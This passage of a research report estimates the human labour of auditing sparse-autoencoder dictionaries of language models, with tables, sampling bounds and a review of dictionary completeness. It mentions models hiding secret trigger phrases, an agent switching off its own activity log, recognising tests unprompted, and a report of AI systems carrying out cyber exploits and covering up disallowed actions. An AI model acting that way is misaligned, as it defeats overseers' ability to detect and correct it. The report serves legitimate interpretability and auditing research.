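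They ablated the latent wherever it fired in ten million tokens. Eighty-two percent of the resulting damage to the model's predictions occurred where "board" was the correct next word. They also traced the latent's activation to a single attention head, which was copying from the earlier "board".

Most of the experiments in the paper took seconds or minutes on one machine, and all of them could run in under an hour. The slow parts needed a person, such as noticing that "expects the word board" was a rival explanation, inventing a sentence that would distinguish it from the first, and reading 68 awkward cases. The models in this study were small, and experiments on a frontier model would take more machine time, but an auditor can leave them running overnight.

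### An estimate for one latent

The figures below are this report's own estimates of the hours a skilled researcher would need to investigate each additional latent once the tools exist. They are not based on any timed in-depth investigation. They exclude the comparison with neurons and the search for a counterpart in a second model, neither of which an audit needs.

| Task | Low | Central | High |
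|---|---|---|---|
| Read examples from the whole activation range and form an interpretation | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Build and check a way of recognising the concept | 0.5 | 4 | 30 |
| Measure specificity and read the false alarms | 0.5 | 3 | 12 |
| Measure sensitivity and read the misses | 0.5 | 4 | 24 |
| Invent text to test rival explanations | 0.5 | 2 | 10 |
| Ablate and steer, and read the results | 0.5 | 3 | 10 |
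| Have a second person check the work, and write it up | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| **Total hours** | **4** | **20** | **100** |

The low column is for a concept that a short program can recognise, such as a script or the "board" pattern, when the first interpretation is right. The central column is for a concept such as errors in code, which a language model can recognise after a researcher has written its instructions and checked its answers. The high column is for a contested concept such as strategic deception.

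Some of the entries come from arithmetic. Reading 200 passages at a little under a minute each takes three hours, and reading 800, roughly the number of images that one researcher sorted for a curve detector, takes 12. This pace is close to that of the experts in *DECODE*, who judged 20 passages at a time. Judging a single passage should be faster, but deciding whether it really involves an abstract concept can easily take up the time saved. Examining 70 misses at two minutes each takes a little over two hours, and the rest of the central figure for sensitivity covers finding which other latents fired in those places.

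The 30 hours for recognising a contested concept would cover 60 test scenarios at half an hour each, with a researcher varying each scenario to find out what the model seems to believe. This is the least certain number in the table, because a second expert might label many of the scenarios differently. The high column is a guess at how many hours a serious attempt would take, and that attempt might still fail.

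Recognising the concept and measuring sensitivity together make up two-fifths of the central figure, so they are the first places to check if that figure seems wrong. A researcher could save several hours on them by trusting a language model's judgement without checking it. This would be risky, because a flawed test produces wrong figures for both specificity and sensitivity, and they would look no different from correct ones.

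On these numbers, the first premise holds. Even an easy latent takes about half a working day, and a typical one takes half a week. At the 70 dollars an hour that experts in *DECODE* earned, a typical latent costs 1,400 dollars. A person working 2,000 hours a year would finish 500 easy latents, 100 typical ones or 20 hard ones. The range is wide, but timing the investigation of a dozen latents would narrow it considerably, and it is a little surprising that no one has reported doing this.

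### What the first latent costs and the next one does not

The table assumes that the tools already exist. An auditor needs a large body of text with the latents' activations recorded, a page of examples for each latent, code for ablation and steering, and a reliable way to send thousands of passages to a language model. For an open model with a published dictionary, much of this is now publicly available. Kissane and colleagues adapted an open-source display for their ratings, and the experts in *DECODE* used activations that Neuronpedia had already collected. Setup might then take about 100 hours. For a new model inside a company, with its own software and security rules, a full person-year seems possible. Both figures are also this reference's own estimates.

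A person-year of preparation adds 500 hours per latent if the team investigates only four latents, two hours if it investigates a thousand, and almost nothing if it investigates a million. This is one reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from the most famous deep dives, in which researchers were inventing the methods as they went along.

A test written for one latent can also sometimes be reused for similar ones. After investigating the "board" latent, Kissane and colleagues suspected that the dictionary held similar latents for other words. They picked out 586 candidates that relied mainly on the same attention head and checked automatically whether each one fired when its own word was due to be copied, which must have taken very little human labour per latent. Of these candidates, 450 passed, compared with 3 of 500 latents in a control group.

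The check was much less rigorous than the original investigation. A latent could pass while missing up to two-fifths of the cases where it should have fired. The researchers call the check a crude proof of concept and expected it to pass some latents wrongly and fail others wrongly. A more thorough version could cut the time spent on many routine latents to well below four hours each, provided that somebody first studies one member of the family closely enough to know what to test for. A person would still have to examine each candidate that fails, and there were 136 in this case.

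## Dictionary sizes and the total labour

The people who train a dictionary choose its size in advance, and published sizes range from 512 latents to more than 33 million. The second premise, that dictionaries hold millions of latents, is therefore true of only some dictionaries. The total for a whole model can be larger than the size of one dictionary, because a dictionary usually describes activations at a single point in the network and a model has many such points.

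### How many latents real dictionaries have

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on their one-layer model, and did their detailed work on one with 4,096. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary of 16 million latents trained on a layer five-sixths of the way through OpenAI's GPT-4.

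Other groups have covered every layer of smaller models. Google's *Gemma Scope* (2024) has more than 400 dictionaries with over 30 million latents in total, many of which probably overlap. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) does the same for the newer Gemma 3 models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provide dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen models.

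| Model | Source | Date | Largest single dictionary | One dictionary at every point covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model | Bricken and colleagues | October 2023 | 131,072 | 131,072 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Templeton and colleagues | May 2024 | 33,554,432 | one layer only |
| GPT-4 | Gao and colleagues | June 2024 | 16 million | one layer only |
| Gemma 2 9B | *Gemma Scope* | August 2024 | 1,048,576 | 16.5 million |
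| Gemma 3 27B | McDougall and colleagues | December 2025 | about 1 million | 49 million |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | *Qwen-Scope* | May 2026 | 131,072 | 6.3 million |
| Qwen3-1.7B | He and colleagues | June 2026 | 65,536 | 5.5 million |

The totals in the last column come from multiplication. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, with dictionaries at three sites in each: the output of the attention heads, the output of the neurons, and the running total that passes to the next layer. The widest size available throughout is 262,144 latents, and 62 × 3 × 262,144 is about 49 million. Million-latent dictionaries exist for only a few layers of the Gemma models. (A comparison of open releases by He and colleagues leaves them out, but Google's own tables include them.)

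Individual dictionaries have not grown steadily. The largest in the table dates from May 2024. The widest dictionaries in *Qwen-Scope*, for a model with 30 billion parameters, have the same number of latents as the widest one that Bricken and colleagues trained on a layer of 512 neurons. Recent public releases have mostly covered more layers rather than making each dictionary wider, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends a width of about 262,000 for most people looking for latents connected to a behaviour. This pattern may not hold for the largest models. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* reports a dictionary for Kimi K2 Thinking, which has over a trillion parameters, but does not give the dictionary's size, and other companies may have large unpublished dictionaries.

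### What makes dictionaries grow

Large dictionaries differ from small ones partly because of feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace a broad one. In the smallest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained, a single latent covers all base64 text. The dictionary of 4,096 latents has three for base64, and the one with 16,384 has many more. A latent for "the" in mathematical writing also splits into narrower ones. The one for machine learning makes words like "dataset" and "classifier" more likely to come next, and the one for abstract algebra does the same for "quotient" and "subgroup". In the dictionaries trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, one San Francisco latent in the smallest becomes two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

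Larger dictionaries also contain latents for concepts that smaller ones lack. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake latents in their two larger dictionaries with no counterpart in the smallest. They also found that a concept has an even chance of getting its own latent when its frequency in the training text is slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, meaning those that ever seem to fire. By this rough rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents. They think their dictionaries are quite likely orders of magnitude too small to capture everything in the layer they studied.

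The size of the model matters too. Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error.

The computing power required is a reason to keep dictionaries smaller. Templeton and colleagues say that finding all the latents in every layer with current methods would take much more of it than training the model itself. Extra width can also make a dictionary worse. When He and colleagues replaced attention outputs with their reconstructions, dictionaries of 65,536 latents preserved the model's performance less reliably than dictionaries of 16,384. They suspect that the wider ones had split stable latents into less consistent fragments. Bricken and colleagues point out that there may be no correct number of latents. If so, an auditor cannot work out the size of the job by counting what is in the model, because it depends on how finely someone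 chooses to divide the model.

### Multiplying latents by hours

With a working year of 2,000 hours, the calculation is

person-years = latents × hours per latent ÷ 2,000

The largest Sonnet dictionary has about 34 million latents. Spending one minute on each would take about 283 person-years, and spending ten hours on each would take 170,000. A hundred people working for a year would have 720 million seconds between them, or about 21 seconds per latent. That is roughly a quarter of the time that the experts in *DECODE* needed to sort a latent into a category, and it leaves no time for testing.

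The estimates for a deep dive were 4 hours for an easy latent, 20 for a typical one and 100 for one whose concept is contested. The table gives the labour in person-years if every latent in a dictionary took the same time.

| Latents | 1 minute | 4 hours | 20 hours | 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 (one-layer model) | 0.03 | 8 | 41 | 205 |
| 131,072 (one layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B) | 1.1 | 260 | 1,300 | 6,600 |
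| 16 million (GPT-4) | 133 | 32,000 | 160,000 | 800,000 |
| 34 million (Claude 3 Sonnet) | 283 | 68,000 | 340,000 | 1.7 million |
| 49 million (all layers of Gemma 3 27B) | 408 | 98,000 | 490,000 | 2.5 million |

Latents in a real dictionary would take different amounts of time, so the last column greatly overestimates the labour for a whole dictionary. The 4-hour column probably underestimates it, because it assumes that a short program could recognise every concept. Anthropic's interpretability team had 18 people when it published the Sonnet work. At 20 hours per latent, a team of that size would finish 1,800 latents a year and need nearly 19,000 years for the largest dictionary.

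### Latents that never fire

These totals include many latents that an auditor could set aside. Dead latents, which did not fire on a large sample of text, are the easiest to exclude. Templeton and colleagues used a sample of 10 million tokens and found that about 2 percent of latents were dead in the dictionary of 1 million, 35 percent in the dictionary of 4 million, and 65 percent in the dictionary of 34 million. Counting only the live latents in the largest dictionary, about 12 million, cuts the central estimate from 340,000 person-years to 120,000.

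In the one-layer dictionary of 4,096 latents, 168 never fired on 100 million examples, and another 292 fired on fewer than one example in a million. Removing both groups leaves 3,636 latents to investigate, only 11 percent fewer.

Dead latents mostly result from flaws in training, so auditors should not count on them to save much work in future. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 percent of latents could die without preventive measures. Two changes to the training method reduced the share to 7 percent in their GPT-4 dictionary. That leaves about 15 million live latents, more than in the largest Sonnet dictionary, which is twice the size. Almost all the dictionaries in *Qwen-Scope* have a negligible number of dead latents.

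Some latents that appear dead may also fire only rarely. A latent that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has a 37 percent chance of not firing at all in a random sample of that size. This could matter for safety, since a latent tied to a secret trigger phrase might fire on almost no ordinary text. The text used to train the Sonnet dictionaries also contained no conversations in the format that Claude uses with its users, so a sample of similar text could miss latents specific to that setting. An auditor can run the apparently dead latents over a much larger and more varied sample, which takes machine time but very little human time, and investigate any that fire.

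### Near-duplicates and families

Totals over all layers overstate the task in another way, because the same concept can have a latent in several layers. McDougall and colleagues encountered this when they combined single-layer dictionaries into one spanning several layers. Their first method kept picking latents from different layers that represented roughly the same concept, so they changed it to exclude the most similar latents in later layers each time it chose one. An auditor could use a similar procedure to avoid investigating a concept dozens of times.

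Nobody knows how much labour this would save. In the extreme case, every latent in Gemma 3 27B would have a copy at all 186 points, and the 49 million latents would reduce to 262,144 distinct ones. Deep dives on those, at 20 hours each, would still take about 2,600 person-years. The real saving must be smaller, because layers compute different things. McDougall and colleagues list matching latents across layers as an open problem.

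Within a single layer, an auditor might investigate families of split latents together. Suppose all 12 million live latents in the largest Sonnet dictionary belonged to families of eleven, as in the San Francisco example, and one investigation could cover a whole family. The auditor would then need about 1.1 million investigations, or 11,000 person-years at 20 hours each. The smallest Sonnet dictionary has about as many latents as there would be families, so the auditor would have gained little by training the larger one. Starting from a much coarser dictionary would reduce the work further, but each family would then be larger and more varied.

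Bricken and colleagues suggest roughly this approach, using a small dictionary as a summary and larger ones for the details. They also found that the families do not form a strict tree, because latents can merge as well as split when the dictionary grows. The details sometimes matter. For example, someone who studied only the single base64 latent in the smallest dictionary would not have learned that the model distinguishes base64 that encodes readable text from other base64, which might interest an auditor worried about hidden messages.

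How much can families save in general? Suppose each family has n members, one deep dive covers the typical members, and a fraction e of the members turn out to be exceptions that need their own deep dives. The labour then falls to about

1/n + e

of the original. Making the families larger shrinks the first term but does nothing to the second. When Kissane and colleagues checked 586 candidates for the family of the "board" latent, 136 failed, or 23 percent. If every failure needed a deep dive, the labour could not fall below 23 percent of the original, however large the family. The check was crude, so the true share of exceptions could be higher or lower.

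One hundred person-years is enough for 10,000 deep dives at 20 hours each. To audit the 12 million live Sonnet latents in that time, an auditor would have to cut the labour by a factor of 1,200. The 12 million already excludes dead latents, and grouping latents into families of eleven would cut the labour by a factor of eleven at most. Even if families could be any size, fewer than one latent in 1,200 could be an exception that needs its own deep dive. Automatic checks would also have to find every exception without human help, because one minute of human attention per latent would take all 100 person-years.

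Auditing one model might reduce the labour of auditing the next. *SharedSAE* (2026) describes a method for training one dictionary across several language models. A new model can then be added by training an encoder and decoder for it, while the latents and their written descriptions stay the same. A description written for one model might not hold for another, though, since the new encoder determines when each latent fires. In the breakdown of the central 20 hours, seven went to reading examples, building a test for the concept and inventing text to test rival explanations, and much of that work could carry over. The measurements of specificity, sensitivity and downstream effect would need repeating, so a reasonable guess is that reuse would save about a third of the labour on each later model.

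### What "impossible" means here

A dictionary is finite, so people could in principle investigate every latent, but the budget is an obstacle. At the earlier rate of 70 dollars an hour, 20-hour deep dives on all 34 million Sonnet latents would cost about 48 billion dollars. Restricting the work to live latents would reduce this to about 17 billion. A few governments and companies could afford that, but they would have trouble finding 120,000 people with the right skills, and they would have to finish the work before the model went out of use.

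Whether it is feasible to audit a dictionary by hand depends on its size. At 20 hours per latent, a dictionary of 16,384 latents would take about 164 person-years, or 20 months for a team of 100, and cost 23 million dollars. This is a lot to spend on a single layer of a single model, but it is an ordinary sum for a large engineering project.

The total labour changes even more with the standard of investigation. Giving each of the 34 million latents in the largest Sonnet dictionary one minute of expert attention would cost about 40 million dollars. A large AI company could afford this, but the experts would only glance at each latent and would not measure its sensitivity.

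Extra money may not help much with contested concepts. If experts disagree about which examples are deceptive, hiring more of them would not resolve the disagreement, even for a dictionary with only one latent for deception.

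## What a safety audit would need to claim about a dictionary

The third premise of the pessimistic argument is that a safety audit needs a deep dive on every latent. Whether this is true depends on what the auditor wants to claim. Call a latent hazardous if knowing its true role would change the verdict of the audit. An auditor might want to make any of these claims:

- Presence: the dictionary contains a hazardous latent.
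- Absence: the dictionary contains no hazardous latent.
- Cause: a particular latent produced a particular piece of behaviour.

A safety audit needs only one example to show that a dictionary contains a harmful latent. If a researcher spends 100 hours on one latent and shows that it makes a model write backdoors into code, that result stands even if nobody has looked at millions of other latents. The researcher does have to study the latent's downstream effect, because a latent that fires on deception may only help the model recognise lies in a novel.

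People who look for a particular concept can also fool themselves. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives the example of an image classifier that detects dogs' heads. The layer just before the dog-head detector already has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. Together these predict a dog's head so well that a researcher can train an accurate "dog detector" on that earlier layer, even though the layer has no such detector of its own.

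A claim of cause starts from something the model did, which limits the search to latents that were active at the time. In Claude 3 Sonnet that is fewer than 300 per token on average. The hard part is the causal inference, and Lamsiyah and colleagues describe several ways to get it wrong. If an experimenter edits a latent and then replaces the whole activation vector with the dictionary's reconstruction, the edit also removes everything that the dictionary failed to capture. The remedy is to change only the latent's own contribution:

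x′ = x + (fᵢ′ − fᵢ) dᵢ

Here fᵢ′ is the latent's new activation. The rest of x stays as it was, including the part that the dictionary cannot explain.

Even a clean edit can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss an earlier counterexample in which a direction had two components. One correlated with the concept but had no connection to the output, while the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. Editing along the combined direction changed the model's answer through a pathway the model had not been using. The opposite mistake is also possible, because ablating a latent the model uses may have no effect if another pathway does the same job. Establishing a cause may therefore take longer than an ordinary deep dive, but the auditor only has to do it for a few latents.

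Of these claims, only absence requires examining the whole dictionary. An auditor who had examined all but one of 12 million latents still could not strictly claim absence, since the last one might be hazardous. So the third premise is true for absence but false for presence and cause. That is still a serious problem, because most people would want a safety audit to establish absence.

### Where the idea of checking every feature came from

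The hope of proving absence goes back at least to "Toy Models of Superposition", a 2022 Anthropic paper on very small networks. The paper called it unclear how anyone could show that a model would never deliberately deceive people. The most promising approach it described was to list all of the model's features, so that researchers could make statements about every feature at once. Such statements might catch hazards that nobody had thought of. In a network without superposition, the list would be the neurons, so the paper treated superposition as the main obstacle.

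They qualified this in a footnote. A complete list of features would make it easy to check that a model had no feature for deceptive behaviour, but they did not expect a useful model to pass, because a model that represents the world has to represent its unpleasant parts too. They hoped instead for subtler claims, for example that none of the deception features take part in certain circuits.

The idea became known as enumerative safety. Cunningham and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, call it "an ambitious dream" and hope that their method is a step towards it. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024), a report on policy and technology, describes a possible audit in which a model would be safe if all its features were safe and desirable for the task, and unsafe if any feature were harmful or had unknown behaviour. By that standard,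 every model with a published dictionary of millions of latents would currently count as unsafe, because most of the latents have at most a short label.

Olah was more cautious about the idea in 2023. He pointed out that machine learning usually deals with averages over a distribution of inputs, whereas "a model will never lie" is a claim about the worst case, including inputs unlike any that researchers have tested. A complete set of features, he suggested, might give researchers "a hook to enumerate over" and so a way to cover all of the model's behaviour. He described this as vague and highly speculative, with a significant chance of not working, and said it would require solving both superposition and scalability. He also suggested that researchers might need to rule out only deliberate failures, but admitted it was very unclear how to capture "deliberate".

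Even if auditors completed the 120,000 person-years of work on the live latents in the largest Sonnet dictionary and found nothing hazardous, their finding would support a claim only about the dictionary. To extend that claim to the model, they would also need to know that the dictionary had left out nothing important.

### What a dictionary leaves out

Bricken and colleagues measured coverage in their one-layer model by replacing the neurons' activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and checking how much worse the model became at predicting text. Loss is the standard measure of prediction error, and the share of loss recovered is

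(L₀ − L_dict) ÷ (L₀ − L_model)

where L₀ is the loss with the neurons' output deleted, L_dict is the loss with the reconstruction in its place, and L_model is the loss of the intact model. The dictionary of 4,096 latents that they studied most closely recovered 79 percent. The largest one, with 131,072 latents, recovered 94.5 percent.

The gaps in larger models are harder to dismiss. Templeton and colleagues report that their Sonnet dictionaries, which covered a single layer, explained at least 65 percent of the variance in its activations, so up to 35 percent could be unexplained. According to Sharkey and colleagues, replacing GPT-4's activations with the reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million latents raised the model's loss to that of a model trained with only 10 percent as much computing power.

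Even a figure close to 100 percent would be weak evidence about rare hazards. Suppose a model behaves dangerously on one token in ten million, and the dictionary misses the mechanism entirely. The reconstruction might make the correct token about 22,000 times less likely in those places, which would add 10 to the loss there (measured in natural logarithms). The average loss would rise by only one millionth, which is too little to notice.

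A more direct test is to look for things that the model can recall but the dictionary lacks. Templeton and colleagues confirmed that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but found latents for only about 60 percent of them, even in the largest dictionary. The other boroughs may still be present in the reconstruction, since the dictionary might represent each one through several broader latents. But an auditor who went through the dictionary entry by entry would not find them. The auditor could miss a hazard in the same way, particularly one that is rare in the autoencoder's training text.

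Some gaps in a dictionary come from the choice of training text. Sharkey and colleagues note that latents depend on the training data and that dictionaries can lack concepts such as refusal, a model's tendency to decline harmful requests. An auditor could reduce these gaps by training the dictionary on conversations as well as web pages, but would have to guess which kinds of text matter.

An auditor can at least report what the dictionary does not cover. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) proposes an audit that describes a target model using latents from a reference panel, and reports structure outside the panel's coverage as a separate residual signal. This is more honest than leaving that structure out of the audit. A large residual would be a good reason to look further, but the auditor would not know from it whether the uncovered structure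 contained a hazard.

### Would a second dictionary contain the same latents?

Checking every latent in a dictionary to prove that something is absent makes most sense if there is one correct list. Paulo and Belrose found that only about 30 percent of latents recurred when they changed the random seed, so an auditor who retrained their dictionary with a new seed could face some 90,000 latents that nobody had examined. The problem was worse for a popular design that keeps a fixed number of latents active than for an older one that penalises total activation. They conclude that researchers should treat a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up the activations, not as an exhaustive list of the features the model uses.

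Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, and some of these improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. They also trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary, which broke many latents into simpler parts. For instance, a latent for Einstein split into latents for scientists, Germany and famous people. They still think sparse autoencoders can be useful, and suggest choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. That is sensible for most research, but it is little help in showing that a dictionary is complete.

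In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) question whether the latents are real features discovered in the model. On artificial data with known features, autoencoders explained 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 9 percent of the true features. On real activations, they compared normal autoencoders with versions whose directions or activation patterns they had constrained to random values. The constrained versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the normal ones, and did about as well on tests of prediction and causal editing.

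These results mainly undermine the scores. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise found similar average scores in a related experiment with randomised language models, and concluded that the metrics need not distinguish learned computation from structure present without training. A deep dive tests a latent much more thoroughly than these scores do, so the evidence for the Arabic-script latent still holds. The results weaken the claim of absence more, because that claim relies on the whole dictionary. If a dictionary can reconstruct well while missing 91 percent of the true features, an auditor cannot use good reconstruction as evidence that the list is nearly complete.

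Later research makes the instability look less severe. Gerasimov and colleagues found that recurring latents carry most of the useful signal. *Position* (2025), which argues that the field should prioritise consistent features, reports that with suitable design choices, matched latents in separately trained dictionaries can reach an average similarity of about 0.80.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets a stricter goal. A method is "identifiable" if independent training runs, given unlimited data, are guaranteed to produce approximately the same dictionary and activations, apart from the order and sign of the latents. Older dictionary learning methods often achieve this. Sparse autoencoders usually allow only positive activations, so they need two latents to represent something that varies in two opposite directions. Such pairs of nearly opposite latents are one known barrier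 to finding a unique solution.

The most encouraging evidence comes from *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026). They assume that every activation vector is a sum of a few features from a fixed set. They prove that if the inputs combine those features in enough ways, only one efficient dictionary can describe the activations exactly. Any smaller dictionary that did so would need at least twice as many features for some inputs. They also prove that, under suitable conditions, an undersized dictionary still recovers real features, starting with those most common in its training text.

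They then tested the theory's predictions on two embedding models, which turn text into vectors for uses such as search. In dictionaries of roughly 4,000 latents, about 70 percent of the latents had a match in every larger dictionary they trained, up to 131,072 latents. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 percent of their latents, while a standard statistical baseline mostly shared none. Some broad latents that had disappeared through feature splitting reappeared at still larger dictionary sizes.

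If this theory holds for language models, a correct list of features may exist, and larger dictionaries would get closer to it. That would answer much of Leask and colleagues' objection. But it would not be much easier to prove that a feature is absent, because dictionaries recover rare features last. A latent for a secret trigger phrase could be among the last to appear, and an auditor would have no obvious way of knowing when to stop enlarging the dictionary.

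### Hazards made of harmless parts

Even with a complete and stable dictionary, an audit that examined latents one at a time could miss hazards that come from their combination. For example, when an AI agent switches off the log of its own activity, the active latents might be for disk space, configuration files, approaching deadlines and users who dislike interruptions. A detailed investigation of any one of these would correctly find it harmless.

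A calculation shows how the usual tests could miss this. Suppose the model takes a dangerous action when the combined push from its latents is greater than 1, and 100 latents each contribute 0.02, for a total of 2. Ablating any one of them reduces the total to 1.98, and the model still acts. If a researcher instead steers with one latent, forcing it to ten times its usual activation on unrelated text, it contributes only 0.2, and the model does not act. All 100 latents pass both tests, although ablating 50 of them at once would prevent the action.

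Real models are more complicated than this sum, but it is not far-fetched. Researchers at Anthropic suspect that code errors and broad topics such as brain science are each spread over several latents. If something as ordinary as a bug involves several latents, there is no reason to expect a single latent to capture deception.

An auditor cannot feasibly check every combination directly. Twelve million latents form 72 trillion pairs, and spending a minute on each would take 600 million person-years. The auditor could ignore pairs that never fire together, but 300 active latents make nearly 45,000 pairs at a single token, and the example above needs groups of 50. Researchers can instead intervene on groups of latents that tend to fire together, or trace circuits for a behaviour they already suspect. The 2022 footnote suggested this kind of approach by framing its claim in terms of circuits.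 Both approaches require choosing which groups or behaviours to study, so the auditor loses the assurance that checking every entry was supposed to give.

Examining every latent, as the third premise requires, is therefore unnecessary for proving presence or cause and insufficient for proving that a model is safe.

### What the laboratories now want from interpretability

Two of the laboratories that did most to develop dictionaries have moved away from complete inventories. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in March 2025, reports an attempt to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training examples. Latents did worse than linear probes, simple classifiers trained directly on the activations with labelled examples. Training the autoencoders on conversations closed about half the gap. The team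 decided to make fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but to keep them as a tool.

This result concerns a hazard that the researchers could already name and give examples of, and probes have the advantage in such cases. The particular hope for dictionaries was that they would reveal hazards nobody had thought to look for, which the experiment did not test.

By December 2025, the change of direction extended beyond autoencoders. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) describe a pivot from ambitious reverse engineering to working directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well. The team did not abandon dictionaries; it released the *Gemma Scope 2* collection the same month.

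Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team's main focus had been a long-term effort to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but over the past year it has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to catch problems by reading their output. Another is that Claude and other systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. People investigating these incidents want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and which parts of the context influenced it.

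Those are mostly questions of cause, and researchers may not need a dictionary to answer them. According to *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of may and june*, the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 used a tool that turns activations into written explanations. Its developers trained it so that a second network could reconstruct the activations from the text. The auditors used it to trace unprompted replies in Russian to malformed training data. They also found signs that the model recognised tests without saying so, at a measured rate above 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations. The noise level was 4 percent, so some of those signals may have been faint.

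The new priorities make sense for laboratories that need to explain incidents and monitor models, but they don't provide a way to show that a dictionary contains no hazardous latents. An auditor will have to make a weaker claim about latents that nobody has examined, such as an upper limit on how common hazardous ones can be.

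## What a random sample of latents can establish

An auditor who cannot investigate every latent could investigate a few hundred at random and draw conclusions about the rest. How much the auditor can learn this way depends mostly on how common the property of interest is.

Suppose the property is a common one, such as having a recognisable meaning, and a share p of all latents has it. The share in a random sample of n latents typically differs from p by about

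√( p(1 − p) / n )

and about 95 percent of samples fall within twice that distance. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, points out that p(1 − p) is greatest when p is one half, so an auditor with no idea of p can plan for that case. With n = 400, the typical error is then 2.5 percentage points. The estimate is therefore good to about ±5 points at worst.

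The size of the dictionary hardly affects the error of an estimate from a random sample. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) gives the correction for a finite population, which multiplies the variance (the square of the typical error) by 1 − n/N, where n is the number of latents sampled and N is the number in the dictionary. For a sample of 400, this factor is 0.98 in a dictionary of 16,384 latents and almost exactly 1 in a dictionary of 34 million. At 20 hours per deep dive, investigating 400 latents would take four person-years in either case.

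### Which samples count as random

These formulas apply only if the latents are chosen at random. Bricken and colleagues hand-picked the four latents they studied in detail, so those results can't be used to estimate how well the other 4,092 would have done. The team addressed that question separately with blind ratings, and their public interface has a "random" sorting option that lets readers draw their own unbiased sample.

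Taking the first 400 latents in the index is also risky. It does no harm if the numbering is arbitrary, but some training methods put the broadest latents at the start of the list. Choosing latents with a random number generator avoids the problem and takes no extra work.

The auditor also has to say which population the sample represents. About 65 percent of the latents in the largest Sonnet dictionary are dead, so 300 draws from the whole dictionary would include only about 105 live ones. It makes more sense to draw all 300 from the live latents and report that the sample excludes the dead ones.

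Even a properly drawn sample can give a misleading result if investigators drop the latents that are too difficult. Suppose they draw 300, clear 285, and give up on 15 because they cannot agree on what counts as deception. Reporting "285 investigated, no hazards" would hide the cases most likely to matter. If all 15 are counted as hazardous, the upper limit on the share of hazardous latents in the dictionary is between 7 and 8 percent, compared with about 1 percent for a clean sample of 300.

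### The rule of three

That 1 percent comes from a short calculation. If a share v of latents is hazardous, one random draw misses them all with probability 1 − v, and n draws miss them all with probability (1 − v)ⁿ. To find the largest share that a clean sample leaves reasonably plausible, set this probability to 5 percent:

(1 − v)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − v) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When v is small, ln(1 − v) is very close to −v, so

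v ≈ 3/n

If n random latents include no hazardous ones, the 95 percent upper bound on the hazardous share is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. The US Food Safety and Inspection Service, which inspects meat, uses the same starting formula. Its *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020) lists 300 samples for a 95 percent chance of detecting a violation that affects 1 percent of the population, and 2,995 for one that affects 0.1 percent.

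Auditors call this approach discovery sampling. *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling (Discover Unacceptable Grid Cells)*, from the US national laboratory PNNL, applies it to contamination in buildings. Inspectors divide the surfaces into equal cells and test a random selection. If every test is clean, they can state with 95 percent confidence that at least, say, 99 percent of the area is acceptable, but not that the whole building is clean.

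### Rare hazards among 34 million latents

If 300 deep dives find no hazardous latents, the bound is 1 percent, so up to 340,000 of the 34 million latents in the largest Sonnet dictionary could still be hazardous. The table shows how slowly the bound improves as the sample grows, and how likely each sample would be to find a hazardous latent if the dictionary contained exactly 100.

| Deep dives | Upper bound if all are clean | Latents that could still be hazardous | Chance of finding one of 100 | Person-years at 20 hours each |
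|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 340,000 | 0.09% | 3 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 34,000 | 0.9% | 30 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 3,400 | 8% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 100 | 95% | 10,000 |

The last row follows from a version of the rule for a fixed number of hazards. If D latents are hazardous and D is fairly large, an auditor must inspect about 3/D of the dictionary to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. For 100 hazards, that is 3 percent of the latents, or about a million here. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, it would be fewer than 500, which a small team could investigate in a year or two. If only one latent is hazardous, the auditor must inspect 95 percent of the dictionary, whatever its size.

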